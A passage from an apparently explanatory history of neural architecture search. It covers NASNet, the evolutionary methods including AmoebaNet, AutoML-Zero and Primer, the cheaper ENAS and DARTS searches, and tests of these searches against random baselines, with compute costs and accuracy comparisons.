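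The 2016 image search took 28 days on 800 GPUs, or 22,400 GPU-days, for pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. The same procedure would have taken far too much computation on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues therefore searched on CIFAR-10 for a small building block, the cell. They then built a network for ImageNet by stacking copies of the cell, each with the same structure but its own weights. They called the result NASNet.

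The idea came from hand-made networks, the best of which already repeated a few motifs many times. NASNet uses two kinds of cell. A normal cell keeps the height and width of its input, and a reduction cell halves them. The controller builds each cell from five blocks, and each block takes five choices:

1. Pick an input, either the output of one of the two previous cells or the result of an earlier block.
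2. Pick a second input from the same options.
3. Pick an operation for the first input.
4. Pick an operation for the second input.
5. Pick a way to combine the two results, by adding them or placing them side by side.

Specifying two cells of five blocks each takes 50 choices. With 13 possible operations, there are about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> sequences of choices, many of which describe the same network.

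The search used 500 GPUs for four days and trained 20,000 designs. To save time, the researchers made each candidate a small network with few repeated cells and trained it for only 20 passes through the training data. They then trained the best 250 designs fully to choose the winner. Their footnote gives the total as 2,000 "GPU-hours", but 500 GPUs for four days is 2,000 GPU-days. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameters Sharing* (2018) gives a figure of 450 GPUs for three to four days, or 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours.

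The cell transferred well. The table compares NASNets of three sizes with hand-made networks, counting the multiply-and-add operations needed to process one image.

| Network on ImageNet | Operations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet (hand-made) | 0.52 billion | 70.9% |
| NASNet, small | 0.56 billion | 74.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (hand-made) | 13.2 billion | 80.1% |
| NASNet, medium | 4.9 billion | 80.8% |
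| ResNeXt-101 (hand-made) | 31.5 billion | 80.9% |
| NASNet, large | 23.8 billion | 82.7% |
| SENet (hand-made) | 42.3 billion | 82.7% |

### How much of NASNet's gain came from the search

The evidence that NASNet beat human designs at equal compute is much stronger than it is for the 2016 networks. The large version matched SENet's accuracy with 1.8 times fewer operations. The medium version came within 0.1 points of ResNeXt-101 with 6.4 times fewer, although the human-designed Inception-ResNet-v2 also came close to that accuracy with fewer operations than ResNeXt-101. If language models' tripling of efficiency each year is any guide, these factors equal about six and twenty months of progress. But they compare the compute needed to run the networks. They equal the compute-equivalent gain only if the rivals needed the same number of training passes, and nobody retrained the rivals under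 NASNet's conditions.

The test was also respectably large for 2017. The researchers chose the cell using small images and short training runs, and it kept its lead on ImageNet at sizes from half a billion to 24 billion operations per image, so the proxy task worked for this family of networks.

The human contribution was large. Zoph and colleagues write that "the overall architectures of the convolutional nets are manually predetermined". They set where the reduction cells go, how many normal cells stand between them and how the number of filters grows. They chose the 13 operations because they were common in published networks, so the search could only rearrange parts that people had invented. They also ran preliminary experiments to shape the search space.

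Later tests suggest that this layout accounts for much of the accuracy. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) replaced the operations in a popular later search space, also built from cells, with a deliberately worse list. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by only 0.18 points, while changing the training recipe shifted it by more than 3 points. In *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) found that the range of networks spanned by ResNeXt, a human design, could be comparable to the more complex spaces used in recent searches.

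NASNet's CIFAR-10 results also show the effect of the training recipe. Its record error of 2.40% relied on cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image. With cutout, NASNet beat the best hand-made network by 0.16 points. Without it, NASNet's error was 2.97%, higher than the hand-made network's 2.86%. Zoph and colleagues also invented ScheduledDropPath, a training technique that switches off random paths through the cell increasingly often as training proceeds. They report that it significantly improved NASNet on both datasets, so some of the lead on ImageNet came from the recipe.

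Zoph and colleagues compared the controller with drawing designs at random from the same space. After 20 training passes, the best design from reinforcement learning was over one percentage point more accurate than the best random one. They still called random search only slightly worse, and took its good performance as a sign that they had built the space well.

### What people believed at the time

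Google's early account, *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* (Le and Zoph, 2017), modestly described the searched designs as "on par" with those of experts. Le and Zoph did see signs of novelty in the recurrent cell, which multiplied two quantities at a point where human designers rarely did. "In a sense it found something we didn't know about," Le told MIT Technology Review (*Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). But multiplication was one of the two ways of combining inputs that Zoph and Le had given the controller to choose from.

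The claims grew larger as the work was publicized. In May 2017 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented it on stage under the name AutoML and told the same magazine that it "could accelerate the whole field". According to Futurism's *Google's AutoML* (2017), he recalled his team joking that they had achieved "AI inception". ScienceAlert (2017) described the method as "essentially teaching AI to teach itself". By October The Next Web (2017) was calling AutoML "better at coding machine-learning systems than the researchers who made it". It cited 82% accuracy on images and a score of 42% at locating objects, compared with 39% for human-made software.

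Those figures resemble NASNet's results on ImageNet and on COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, where NASNet scored 43.1% against 39.1% for the best earlier system. But NASNet used larger input images, and it scored 40.7% at the earlier system's image size. AutoML also did not write code in any general sense, since it filled in strings from lists of options.

The idea of AI that builds ever better AI fits the experiments even less well, because the search did not improve the controller that ran it. NASNet's controller was an ordinary LSTM with 100 units, although the 2016 search had already produced a recurrent cell that Zoph and Le reported as better than the LSTM.

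In MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017), Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, asked whether automation could "eliminate the need for a lot of machine-learning expertise". Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had explored similar ideas in the 1990s, said in the same article that the method needed too much computing power to replace experts yet. Le and Zoph laughed when a reporter asked whether they were putting themselves out of a job.

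### What became of the designs

Zoph and Le released their recurrent cell in TensorFlow, Google's software for building networks, but the Transformer soon displaced recurrent networks from the leading language models.

NASNet lasted longer. *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, November 2017) announced that Google had released the trained networks for anyone to use. Others used them as ready-made components. For example, *Material Recognition for Automated Progress Monitoring using Deep Learning Methods* (2020) compares the small NASNet with other networks for recognising materials in photographs. Google also turned the approach into a commercial service, Cloud AutoML, which 9to5Google's *Google’s Cloud AutoML service handles all the heavy work* describes as a product for businesses without machine-learning expertise.

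The cell influenced research the longest, since many later searches also looked for a small block to repeat. Le and other Google researchers soon explored NASNet's search space with an evolutionary algorithm instead of the controller, which let them test whether reinforcement learning had any advantage over a simpler method.

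## Search by evolution: Real, So and Le, 2017 to 2021

An evolutionary search keeps a collection of designs, copies the better ones with small random changes, and discards others to make room. Researchers applied this idea to neural networks long before deep learning, under the name neuroevolution. At first they evolved only the weights of a network whose structure a person had fixed. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen used an algorithm called NEAT to show that it was better to evolve the structure at the same time. NEAT can change a weight, add a connection between two existing nodes, or insert a new node within a connection. It can also merge two networks into one. The resulting networks were tiny by modern standards, and most deep-learning researchers doubted that evolution could match hand-made designs. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues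 (2017) set out to show that it could, given enough computing power.

### A search that starts from almost nothing

Esteban Real and his colleagues at Google Brain, Quoc Le among them, started each search with 1,000 networks that had a single layer and no convolutions. These were very bad at recognising images. The researchers chose this starting point on purpose, so that their own knowledge of good designs would have little influence on the result. A group of 250 computers then worked on the population at the same time, each repeating four steps:

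1. Pick two networks at random and compare their accuracy on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images kept out of training.
2. Delete the worse one and copy the better one.
3. Make one random change, a mutation, to the copy.
4. Train the copy for 25,600 steps of 50 images each, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.

The eleven kinds of mutation included inserting or removing a convolution, changing the size or number of its filters, adding or removing a connection that skips layers, and changing the learning rate. Real and colleagues picked them because they resemble changes a human designer might try. Numerical settings could take almost any value. A layer with 10 filters, for example, could have anywhere from 5 to 20 after one mutation.

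In 25,600 steps a network goes through its training images about 28 times, too few to train a large network properly. The researchers therefore let each mutated copy inherit its parent's trained weights for every layer whose shape had not changed. One mutation changes nothing, so it only trains the network for longer. Training accumulates over the generations, so the search ends with a network that needs no retraining. Without inheritance, accuracy fell from about 94% to 92.2%.

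| Network on CIFAR-10 | Weights | Accuracy | Within the search space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (hand-made) | 1.7 million | 93.4% | yes |
| Evolved network | 5.4 million | 94.6% | yes |
| Wide ResNet (hand-made) | 36.5 million | 96.0% | yes |
| DenseNet (hand-made) | 25.6 million | 96.7% | no |

The evolved network beat the designs of a year or two earlier but not the best of its own time. The search could have built the Wide ResNet, which was 1.4 points more accurate, but did not. Real and colleagues observed that populations get stuck. They explain this with the extreme case of a population of two. If any one mutation makes a network worse, that network always beats its child, so a better design two mutations away can never appear. Larger populations got stuck less badly. The search also tried skip connections and often rejected them, although the best hand-made networks relied on them.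 Some of the evolved networks stacked convolutions with no activation function in between, which gains nothing.

Each of the five runs took about 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, roughly four times as many as training the large Transformer of 2017. The average accuracy was 94.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. As a control, the researchers copied and deleted networks at random instead of by accuracy, and reached only 87.3% in the same time on the same hardware. But the random runs produced mostly small networks and used only 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the two methods had equal hardware time but very unequal compute.

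### Regularized evolution, line by line

A year later, in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues replaced their nearly unlimited search space with the one Zoph and colleagues had built for NASNet, in which a program designs a small cell and people decide how to stack it. They also changed the rule for which network to delete. Their algorithm has three settings: the population size P, the sample size S, and the total number of networks to train, C.

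1. Create an empty queue, the population, and an empty list, the history.
2. Generate a random design, train it, measure its accuracy, and add it to the right-hand end of the queue and to the history. Repeat until the queue holds P networks.
3. Draw S networks from the queue at random. The same network may come up more than once.
4. Make the most accurate network in this sample the parent.
5. Copy the parent's design and apply one random mutation to get the child.
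6. Train the child from scratch, measure its accuracy, and add it to the right-hand end of the queue and to the history.
7. Remove the network at the left-hand end of the queue, which is always the oldest.
8. Go back to line 3 until the history holds C networks.
9. Return the most accurate network in the history.

The researchers used P = 100, S = 25 and C = 20,000. A mutation either connects one operation in the cell to a different input or replaces the operation with another from a list of eight, though 5% of mutations leave the design unchanged. Line 9 can still pick a network that scored well by luck, so the researchers took the best 20 designs from each search, enlarged them and trained them again at full length.

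The usual version of this algorithm differs only in line 7, where it removes the least accurate network in the sample. This is a problem because an accuracy score depends partly on luck.

Suppose a population has five networks, A to E from oldest to newest, with scores of 90.0, 92.0, 89.5, 91.0 and 89.8. B's score was lucky, because its design would average 90.0 over many training runs. The other scores are accurate. For simplicity, the sample is always the whole population. Mutations change the accuracy a little, so B's children score around 90 and D's children around 91.

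| Cycle | Removing the worst: parent | Child's score | Removed | Removing the oldest: parent | Child's score | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 90.2 | C (89.5) | B | 90.2 | A |
| 2 | B | 89.9 | E (89.8) | B | 89.9 | B |
| 3 | B | 90.1 | B's second child (89.9) | D | 91.3 | C |
| 4 | B | 89.7 | A (90.0) | D's child | 91.2 | D |

If the program removes the worst network, B remains the parent until some child scores above 92.0, which takes a real improvement of two points or another lucky score. D, the best design in the original population, never gets a child. If the program removes the oldest network, B disappears after two cycles and D takes over. B's design could have stayed only if a copy had scored well when trained again, which probably wouldn't have happened.

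The effect is larger at the real settings. With 25 draws from 100 networks, each network appears in the sample in about 22% of cycles. The top scorer would therefore have about 22 children in its lifetime of 100 cycles. If the program never removed it and nothing outscored it, it could have about 4,400 children by the end of the search.

Removing the oldest design means that even a good one disappears unless its descendants do well. The experiments suggest that the rule is still worth using. In small tests on five combinations of dataset and search space, it gave significantly better accuracy than removing the worst design in four. The exception was a greyscale version of ImageNet, where the runs were very short. Real and colleagues also tried a toy problem with no neural networks, in which the program looks for a string of zeros and the only difficulty is random noise in the scores. Both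 rules did equally well on short strings, and removing the oldest did better on long ones. They call this circumstantial evidence for their explanation and leave a proper test to others.

### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search on equal terms

Zoph and colleagues had searched this space with reinforcement learning, so Real and colleagues could compare evolution with it directly. They used the same code to build, train and score the networks, and the same 450 GPUs. They ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, and every run trained 20,000 networks in about a week, or some 3,150 GPU-days. Before these runs, they tuned evolution by trying five settings and the reinforcement learning controller by trying eight learning rates. Zoph's group had already tuned the controller's other settings.

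Evolution, the simpler method, improved faster than reinforcement learning at the start, reaching half of the final accuracy in roughly half the time. By the end the two were level, and both were ahead of random search. After the researchers enlarged the winning designs, the evolved networks were as accurate as those from reinforcement learning but needed fewer operations per image, and they were more accurate than the random ones at a similar number of operations. In smaller tests with other datasets and larger search spaces, evolution beat or tied with reinforcement learning, and both beat random search. Evolution's advantage was mostly speed, and Real and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning might have overtaken it with more careful tuning.

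They named the best evolved design AmoebaNet-A. On CIFAR-10 it had an error of 3.34% with 3.2 million weights, against 3.41% for a NASNet of about the same size. The results on ImageNet were similarly close.

| Network on ImageNet | Operations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PolyNet (hand-made) | 34.7 billion | 81.3% |
| Dual-Path-Net-131 (hand-made) | 32.0 billion | 81.5% |
| NASNet, large | 23.8 billion | 82.7% |
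| AmoebaNet-A | 23.1 billion | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | 104 billion | 83.9% |

The record of 83.9% drew attention, but it took 4.5 times as many operations as the smaller version, and the researchers did not enlarge a hand-made network to the same size for comparison. The smaller version, at 23.1 billion operations, is more informative. It clearly beats the hand-made networks in the table and beats NASNet by a tenth of a point. The table omits SENet, NASNet's closest hand-made rival, because SENet's inventors had tested it on a different version of ImageNet. AmoebaNet-A saves about 1.8-fold in operations against SENet, the same as NASNet. Changing the search method within the same search space therefore added almost nothing to the gain over human designs.

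The one direct comparison of training cost comes from DAWNBench, a Stanford competition, where AmoebaNet-D won for the cheapest training of an ImageNet classifier to a fixed accuracy. It cost $49.30, 16% less than the runner-up, a ResNet on the same hardware. If language models' threefold yearly gain is a fair yardstick, that is less than two months of progress. The search was also not solely responsible for the result. The researchers had looked at which mutations were still helping late in a search, applied more of them by hand, halved the numerical precision and changed the learning-rate schedule.

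### AutoML-Zero: evolving the learning algorithm itself

In all these searches, people had supplied the convolutions, the optimiser and the rule for correcting weights. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried searching without supplying these. They searched short computer programs built from 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a matrix or taking a sine. They excluded derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

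Each program has three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an input into a guess, and Learn uses the right answer to change the memory. To score a program, the computer runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs only Predict on new examples. The populations start with empty programs. A mutation inserts or removes one instruction, rewrites a whole part at random, or changes one instruction's argument. The search again uses regularized evolution, which removes the oldest program in each cycle.

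Good programs in this space are extremely rare. For linear regression, the simplest kind of learning problem, random search found one acceptable program in ten million, even though the researchers had restricted the operations and fixed the program's length. Evolution was five times as efficient there, and its lead grew as the problems became harder. The search also had to be fast. Each processor core could score 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, partly because the software recognised programs that did the same thing in different ways and scored them only once. The main experiment used 10,000 processes.

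The first notable result came from an artificial problem. A "teacher" network with two layers and random weights labelled the data, and evolution had to find a program that predicted the labels. With a single teacher, the best program contained the teacher's weights. With 100 different teachers this no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learned its weights by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. The program handled the second layer only approximately, but it worked. The researchers had helped considerably by allowing only the operations that such a network needs.

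They removed that help in the next experiment and offered 58 operations for Predict and Learn. The task was to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 or MNIST pictures, MNIST being a collection of handwritten digits. In 13 of 20 runs the resulting program beat a hand-designed network with two layers. Researchers found several known techniques in the best one:

- it added random noise to the inputs;
- it multiplied two versions of the input together instead of only taking weighted sums;
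- it rescaled each correction to a fixed length;
- it made its predictions with the sum of all the weights it had held during training, a close relative of a standard method called weight averaging.

The techniques also varied with the task. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 searches added noise inside the network, which helps prevent memorisation, while none of the 30 control searches with 800 examples did. When training had to be fast, all 30 searches made the learning rate shrink over time, compared with 3 of the 30 control searches.

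These tasks were tiny. A CIFAR-10 picture is 3,072 numbers, and during the search the programs received a version compressed to between 8 and 256. On full-size pictures the best program told two classes apart with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network, which the researchers tuned with the same total compute. A DenseNet picks the right class out of ten 96.7% of the time. Real and colleagues point out that their programs could not represent convolutions, and that a deep network would have required evolving every layer separately. They also had to simplify the evolved code and test pieces of it by hand to understand why it worked. AutoML-Zero therefore shows that a search can reach familiar ideas with little human input, but its tasks were too small to show whether an unfamiliar idea would be useful.

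### The Evolved Transformer and an independent test

David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le had meanwhile applied evolution to the Transformer. They found the Evolved Transformer (2019) by searching on machine translation, starting from a population of Transformers. Their search space extended NASNet's so that it could represent the Transformer. According to *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020), the design runs convolutions and attention along two parallel paths, and did better than attention alone. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) reports that the search cost up to $150,000 and used 200 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The method proposed in that paper cost about $1,250 per search on eight GPUs and did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four runs.

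Researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but it was unclear whether any would help outside the experiments that introduced them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), also mostly at Google, tested over 40 of them in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, using the same software and training settings for each. The networks had 12 layers to read a text and 12 to write one, and the standard version had 223 million weights. The researchers trained each network on web text, then adapted it to language understanding, summarising and question answering. They also trained each design separately for English–German translation.

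| Variant | Origin | Weights | Final loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | people | 223 million | 1.838 |
| Evolved Transformer | evolutionary search | 217 million | 1.863 |
| RMS normalisation | people | 223 million | 1.821 |
| GeGLU activation | people | 223 million | 1.792 |
| SwiGLU activation | people | 223 million | 1.789 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture of experts) | people | 1.1 billion | 1.758 |

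The Evolved Transformer had a worse loss than the plain Transformer, by several times the variation between repeated runs in the first part of training. Its translation score was practically the same, 26.58 BLEU against 26.62, with 11% fewer operations. But it took 12% fewer training steps per second, so the reduction in operations did not save time. On summarising, it scored 10.76 against the plain Transformer's 17.78. It beat the plain Transformer on language understanding and question answering.

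Most of the hand-made changes also failed. The ones that helped were mostly small, like the SwiGLU activation, or needed many more weights, or slowed the network, or came from people working in the same software that Narang and colleagues used for the test. SwiGLU passes one weighted sum of the input through an activation function, then multiplies the result by a second weighted sum.

One objection is that a new design needs its own settings, and Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed. To test this, they tried 25 configurations of a variant called the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first loss of 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, still worse than the plain Transformer's 2.182. They argue that a really useful change shouldn't depend on delicate tuning. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code for reimplementation errors. Six replied, and all six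 confirmed it was correct. Tuning one variant doesn't rule out the objection for the others, but the result should worry anyone running a search, because a program that scores designs in a single piece of software may select for that software's quirks.

### Primer

So and Le took this into account in their next search, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), which looked for a Transformer that takes less compute to train. They then tested the result in three separate codebases. Each candidate was a short program that defined one block of a language model using basic TensorFlow operations, such as adding, taking a logarithm or multiplying matrices, rather than ready-made parts such as attention.

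A candidate's score was its perplexity on a standard collection of English text after the equivalent of 24 hours of training on one TPU. This fixed budget favours changes that reduce total compute. For example, a change that doubles the time per step but needs only a third as many steps makes training 1.5 times as fast. To shorten the search, the program trained candidates for at most seven hours and stopped any in the weaker half at checkpoints along the way. This brought the average down to 1.1 hours, so searching about 25,000 candidates took around 27,500 TPU-hours. The researchers then retrained the top 100.

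The search space was so open that 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The researchers therefore filled the first population with copies of the Transformer, the best human design, divided into subprograms as a person would divide it. Evolution could then change anything inside the block.

Two of its changes account for most of the gain:

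- **Squared ReLU.** The activation function of the original Transformer, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Primer also squares the positive ones, so −2 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 9.
- **A depthwise convolution in attention.** After the network has computed the queries, keys and values, a small filter mixes each entry with the same entry for the two preceding words. The fifth entry of a word's query, for example, becomes a weighted sum of the fifth entries for that word and the two before it.

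The rest of the evolved program was less useful. It shared some weights between queries and keys, which generally hurt, and multiplied some values by −1.12, which made no difference. It also made the fully connected layers much wider. This greatly improved networks of about 35 million weights, but the gain faded in larger ones, so the researchers left the change out. A search on a small proxy task can favor changes like this, whose benefits don't last at larger scale. People had to sort the good changes from the bad ones, and they recommended a version with just the two changes above.

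| Test | Weights | Rival | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search task | 35 million | plain Transformer | at least 1.7 |
| Two larger text collections | 110 million | plain Transformer | at least 1.8 |
| Web text, large budget | 537 million | original T5, a Google Transformer | 4.2 |
| Web text, large budget | 537 million | Transformer with SwiGLU and RMS normalisation | 2 |
| Copy of a small GPT-3 | 1.9 billion | Transformer with a GELU activation | 3 |

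In the last test, Primer used a third of the rival's compute to match it on text prediction and, broadly, on 27 other language tasks. It was better on five of those tasks, worse on one and level on 21.

Primer's headline gain of 4.2 depends heavily on which model it is compared with. Reaching the original T5's final perplexity of 13.25 took 15,700 TPU-hours with T5 itself, 4,600 with the Transformer with SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, and 3,800 with Primer. Changes that people had already made reduced the compute by a factor of 3.4, and Primer reduced it by a further factor of 1.2, or about two months of progress at the usual rate. At a better perplexity, 12.69, Primer needed half as much compute as the improved Transformer, or between seven and eight months of progress.

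So and colleagues present Primer's savings as growing with scale, which would make it more valuable for large models, but their own measurements show a constant factor when network size is matched to compute. They chose the best network size, from 23 million to 385 million weights, for each amount of training compute, C. Loss then followed a curve of the form a·C<sup>−k</sup>, and k was about the same for Primer and the Transformer, whereas the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute. A constant factor of 2 saves 500 hours on a run of 1,000 and 5,000 hours on a run of 10,000. Primer's factor does grow if the network's size stays fixed, because a network trained for too long improves very slowly and the weaker one takes ever longer to catch up. So and colleagues admit that a comparison like this can be "gamed" by overtraining the rival, so they copied T5's published training set-up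 exactly to avoid making that choice themselves.

They also state that their largest tests were orders of magnitude smaller than the full GPT-3, which has about 90 times as many weights as their biggest network. Among models that first read a text and then write one, the kind Narang and colleagues had tested, Primer did no better than the Transformer with SwiGLU and RMS normalisation.

### What is left of the evolved changes

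Squared ReLU has survived best, though it closely resembles earlier work. A year before Primer, Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors and later a co-author of Primer, had proposed a family of gated activations that includes SwiGLU. One of them, ReGLU, multiplies a weighted sum Ux by max(Vx, 0). If the weights U and V are the same, this is exactly squared ReLU. So and colleagues noticed the connection and found that squared ReLU did better than more complicated related activations in their experiments.

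A larger test came from the Chinese company Tencent in May 2026. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 designs with 1.2 billion weights under one recipe. The baseline, a standard Transformer with SwiGLU, averaged 48.3% on 12 language tests, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across three seeds. Squared ReLU averaged 48.8%, which is at best a small improvement. The difference would be significant if it were the only comparison, but not after the strictest correction for making 19 comparisons.

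The same experiment tested a newer form of another of Primer's changes. Primer normalised the numbers before attention but after the fully connected layers, which So and colleagues had found helped only in some cases. HybridNorm, proposed in 2025, does the same. It was one of only two changes to pass the strict correction at 1.2 billion weights, with a gain of 0.7 points. At 3 billion weights its training broke down with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a different recipe might stabilise it. Their 20 designs do not include Primer's depthwise convolution.

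## Cheaper searches and the test against random choice

The search behind AmoebaNet discarded the trained weights of nearly all its candidate networks. In 2018 two methods, ENAS and DARTS, cut the compute needed for a search from thousands of GPU-days to a few. Other groups could then repeat the searches, and in 2019 three of them tested whether the searches did better than picking designs at random.

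### ENAS: one network that contains all the others

Weight sharing means training one large network that contains every candidate design, so that no candidate needs training from scratch. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) represents all the possible connections and operations as a single graph, and each design is a part of that graph. If two designs both put a 3×3 convolution at the same place, they use the same weights there, so training one partly trains the other.

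Their method, ENAS, keeps the LSTM controller and the REINFORCE rule of the earlier Google searches, and alternates between two phases:

1. Train the shared weights for one pass through the training data. For each batch of images the controller draws one design, and only the weights in that design change.
2. Hold the shared weights fixed and train the controller, typically for 2,000 steps. The reward is the accuracy of the drawn design on one batch of validation images.

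At the end, the program draws several designs from the controller, scores each on a single validation batch and retrains only the best one from scratch.

The search for image cells took 11.5 hours on one GPU. By Pham and colleagues' estimate of the GPU time used to find NASNet, this was about a 3,000-fold saving, well above the 1,000-fold they claimed. With cutout, the design the search found had an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than NASNet's 2.65%.

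Shared weights are a compromise between designs. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that the training is not guaranteed to converge and that no single design can reach its best performance. The search works only if the designs' performance with shared weights still ranks them in roughly the right order.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether ENAS's results came from the search or from the search space. One randomly drawn recurrent cell had a perplexity of 81.2 on the Penn Treebank, against 55.8 for the ENAS cell. One random pair of image cells had an error of 6.77%, against 3.54% for ENAS without cutout. Each comparison used a single random draw, so the gaps are less decisive than they look.

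### DARTS: turning the choice into numbers

A controller learns from trial and error because a choice between two operations has no gradient. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, gave it one. In their cells, each connection between two nodes, called an edge, carries an operation. During the search, every edge runs all the candidate operations at once and mixes their outputs:

ō(x) = Σ<sub>o</sub> p<sub>o</sub> · o(x), with p<sub>o</sub> = exp(α<sub>o</sub>) / Σ<sub>o′</sub> exp(α<sub>o′</sub>)

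Here x is the input to the edge, o(x) is the output of operation o, and α<sub>o</sub> is a trainable score for that operation. The softmax turns the scores into shares p<sub>o</sub> that add up to 1.

The network now has two sets of numbers to learn, the ordinary weights w and the scores α. The aim is to find the scores with the lowest validation loss when the weights are the best possible ones for those scores:

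minimise L<sub>val</sub>(w\*(α), α) over α, where w\*(α) minimises L<sub>train</sub>(w, α)

Solving this exactly would mean training the network to the end after every small change in the scores. DARTS alternates single steps instead:

1. Move the scores α slightly in the direction that lowers the validation loss. The program computes this loss at w − ξ∇<sub>w</sub>L<sub>train</sub>(w, α), which is where the weights would be after one more training step of size ξ.
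2. Move the weights w slightly in the direction that lowers the training loss.

Setting ξ to 0 skips the look-ahead and takes less compute, but the best design it found had an error of 3.00% instead of 2.76%. Keeping the two sets of images separate matters more. When Liu and colleagues alternated the same two steps on the pooled images, the error rose to 4.16%, higher than with their random search.

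Suppose an edge has three candidates: a 3×3 convolution, max pooling and a skip connection, which copies its input. For one entry of the picture they output 6, 3 and 0. All scores start at 0, so the mixed output is the average, 3. Suppose also that the validation loss falls by 1 for each unit this output rises. The gradient for each score is then −1 × p<sub>o</sub> × (o(x) − 3), and the program takes a step of size 0.3 in the opposite direction.

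| | Convolution | Max pooling | Skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Share at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Gradient of the loss | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Score after the step | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Share after the step | 0.437 | 0.324 | 0.240 |

The mixed output rises to 3.59. In the second step the convolution's weights also change, by an amount proportional to the convolution's share, so an operation with a larger share learns faster.

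When the search ends, DARTS has to turn the mixture into an ordinary network. If the final scores are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3, the shares are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. The program keeps the convolution and deletes the other two operations, although they supplied more than half of the mixture. With the outputs above, the edge's output would jump from 3.86 to 6. Each node in an image cell then keeps only its two strongest incoming edges. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture and the final network may not match, and they train the final network from scratch.

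One DARTS search took a day on one GPU. The researchers ran four and kept the best, using 4 GPU-days in total, a five-hundredth of the figure they gave for NASNet. When they trained the networks with their own code, the DARTS cell had an error of 2.76%, NASNet 2.83% and AmoebaNet-A 3.12%. On ImageNet, at about 570 million operations per image, DARTS was 73.3% accurate and NASNet 74.0%. DARTS therefore greatly reduced the computation needed for the search but did not find a clearly better network. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a survey, still bases its account of gradient-based search on the steps DARTS uses, and notes that most such methods search only for a cell.

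The random baseline was stronger in the DARTS paper than in the ENAS paper. The best of 24 random designs had an error of 3.29%, and the best of eight random recurrent cells had a perplexity of 59.4, against 55.7 for DARTS. Liu and colleagues called random search competitive and took this as a sign of how much the design of the search space matters.

### Random search with an equal budget

Real and colleagues had given random search the same number of trials as evolution when they tested AmoebaNet, but the cheaper methods faced only a handful of random designs. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much compute as DARTS, in the same search spaces and with the same final training. They tried two versions:

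- **Early stopping.** Every random design trains for one pass through the data. The best quarter then train four times as long, and so on up to 300 passes. This covered over 300 designs on the Penn Treebank and over 700 on CIFAR-10.
- **Shared weights.** Randomly drawn designs train one set of shared weights, which then score thousands of other random designs. There is no controller and there are no trainable scores.

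| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search, shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |

On CIFAR-10, DARTS beat random search with shared weights by 0.07 points, averaged over ten final training runs with different seeds. That gap is smaller than either method's standard deviation. On the Penn Treebank, random search beat DARTS, but a hand-made LSTM with an improved output layer beat both, with a perplexity of 54.4.

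Repeating the whole search changed the results by as much as changing the method. A second run of random search with shared weights ended at 56.5 instead of 55.5, and six runs on CIFAR-10 had errors between 2.85% and 3.00%. When Li and Talwalkar retrained the four designs from their DARTS runs, the design that ranked first after 100 passes ranked last after 600.

Li and Talwalkar's comparison slightly favours random search with shared weights, because they adjusted its settings over several rounds. They report that they also scored its CIFAR-10 candidates on the test images. Neither objection applies to random search with early stopping, which ran with nearly default settings. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers on new search methods published at leading conferences since 2018, and found that none supplied enough code, seeds and settings to reproduce its results exactly.

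### Searches against a single random pick

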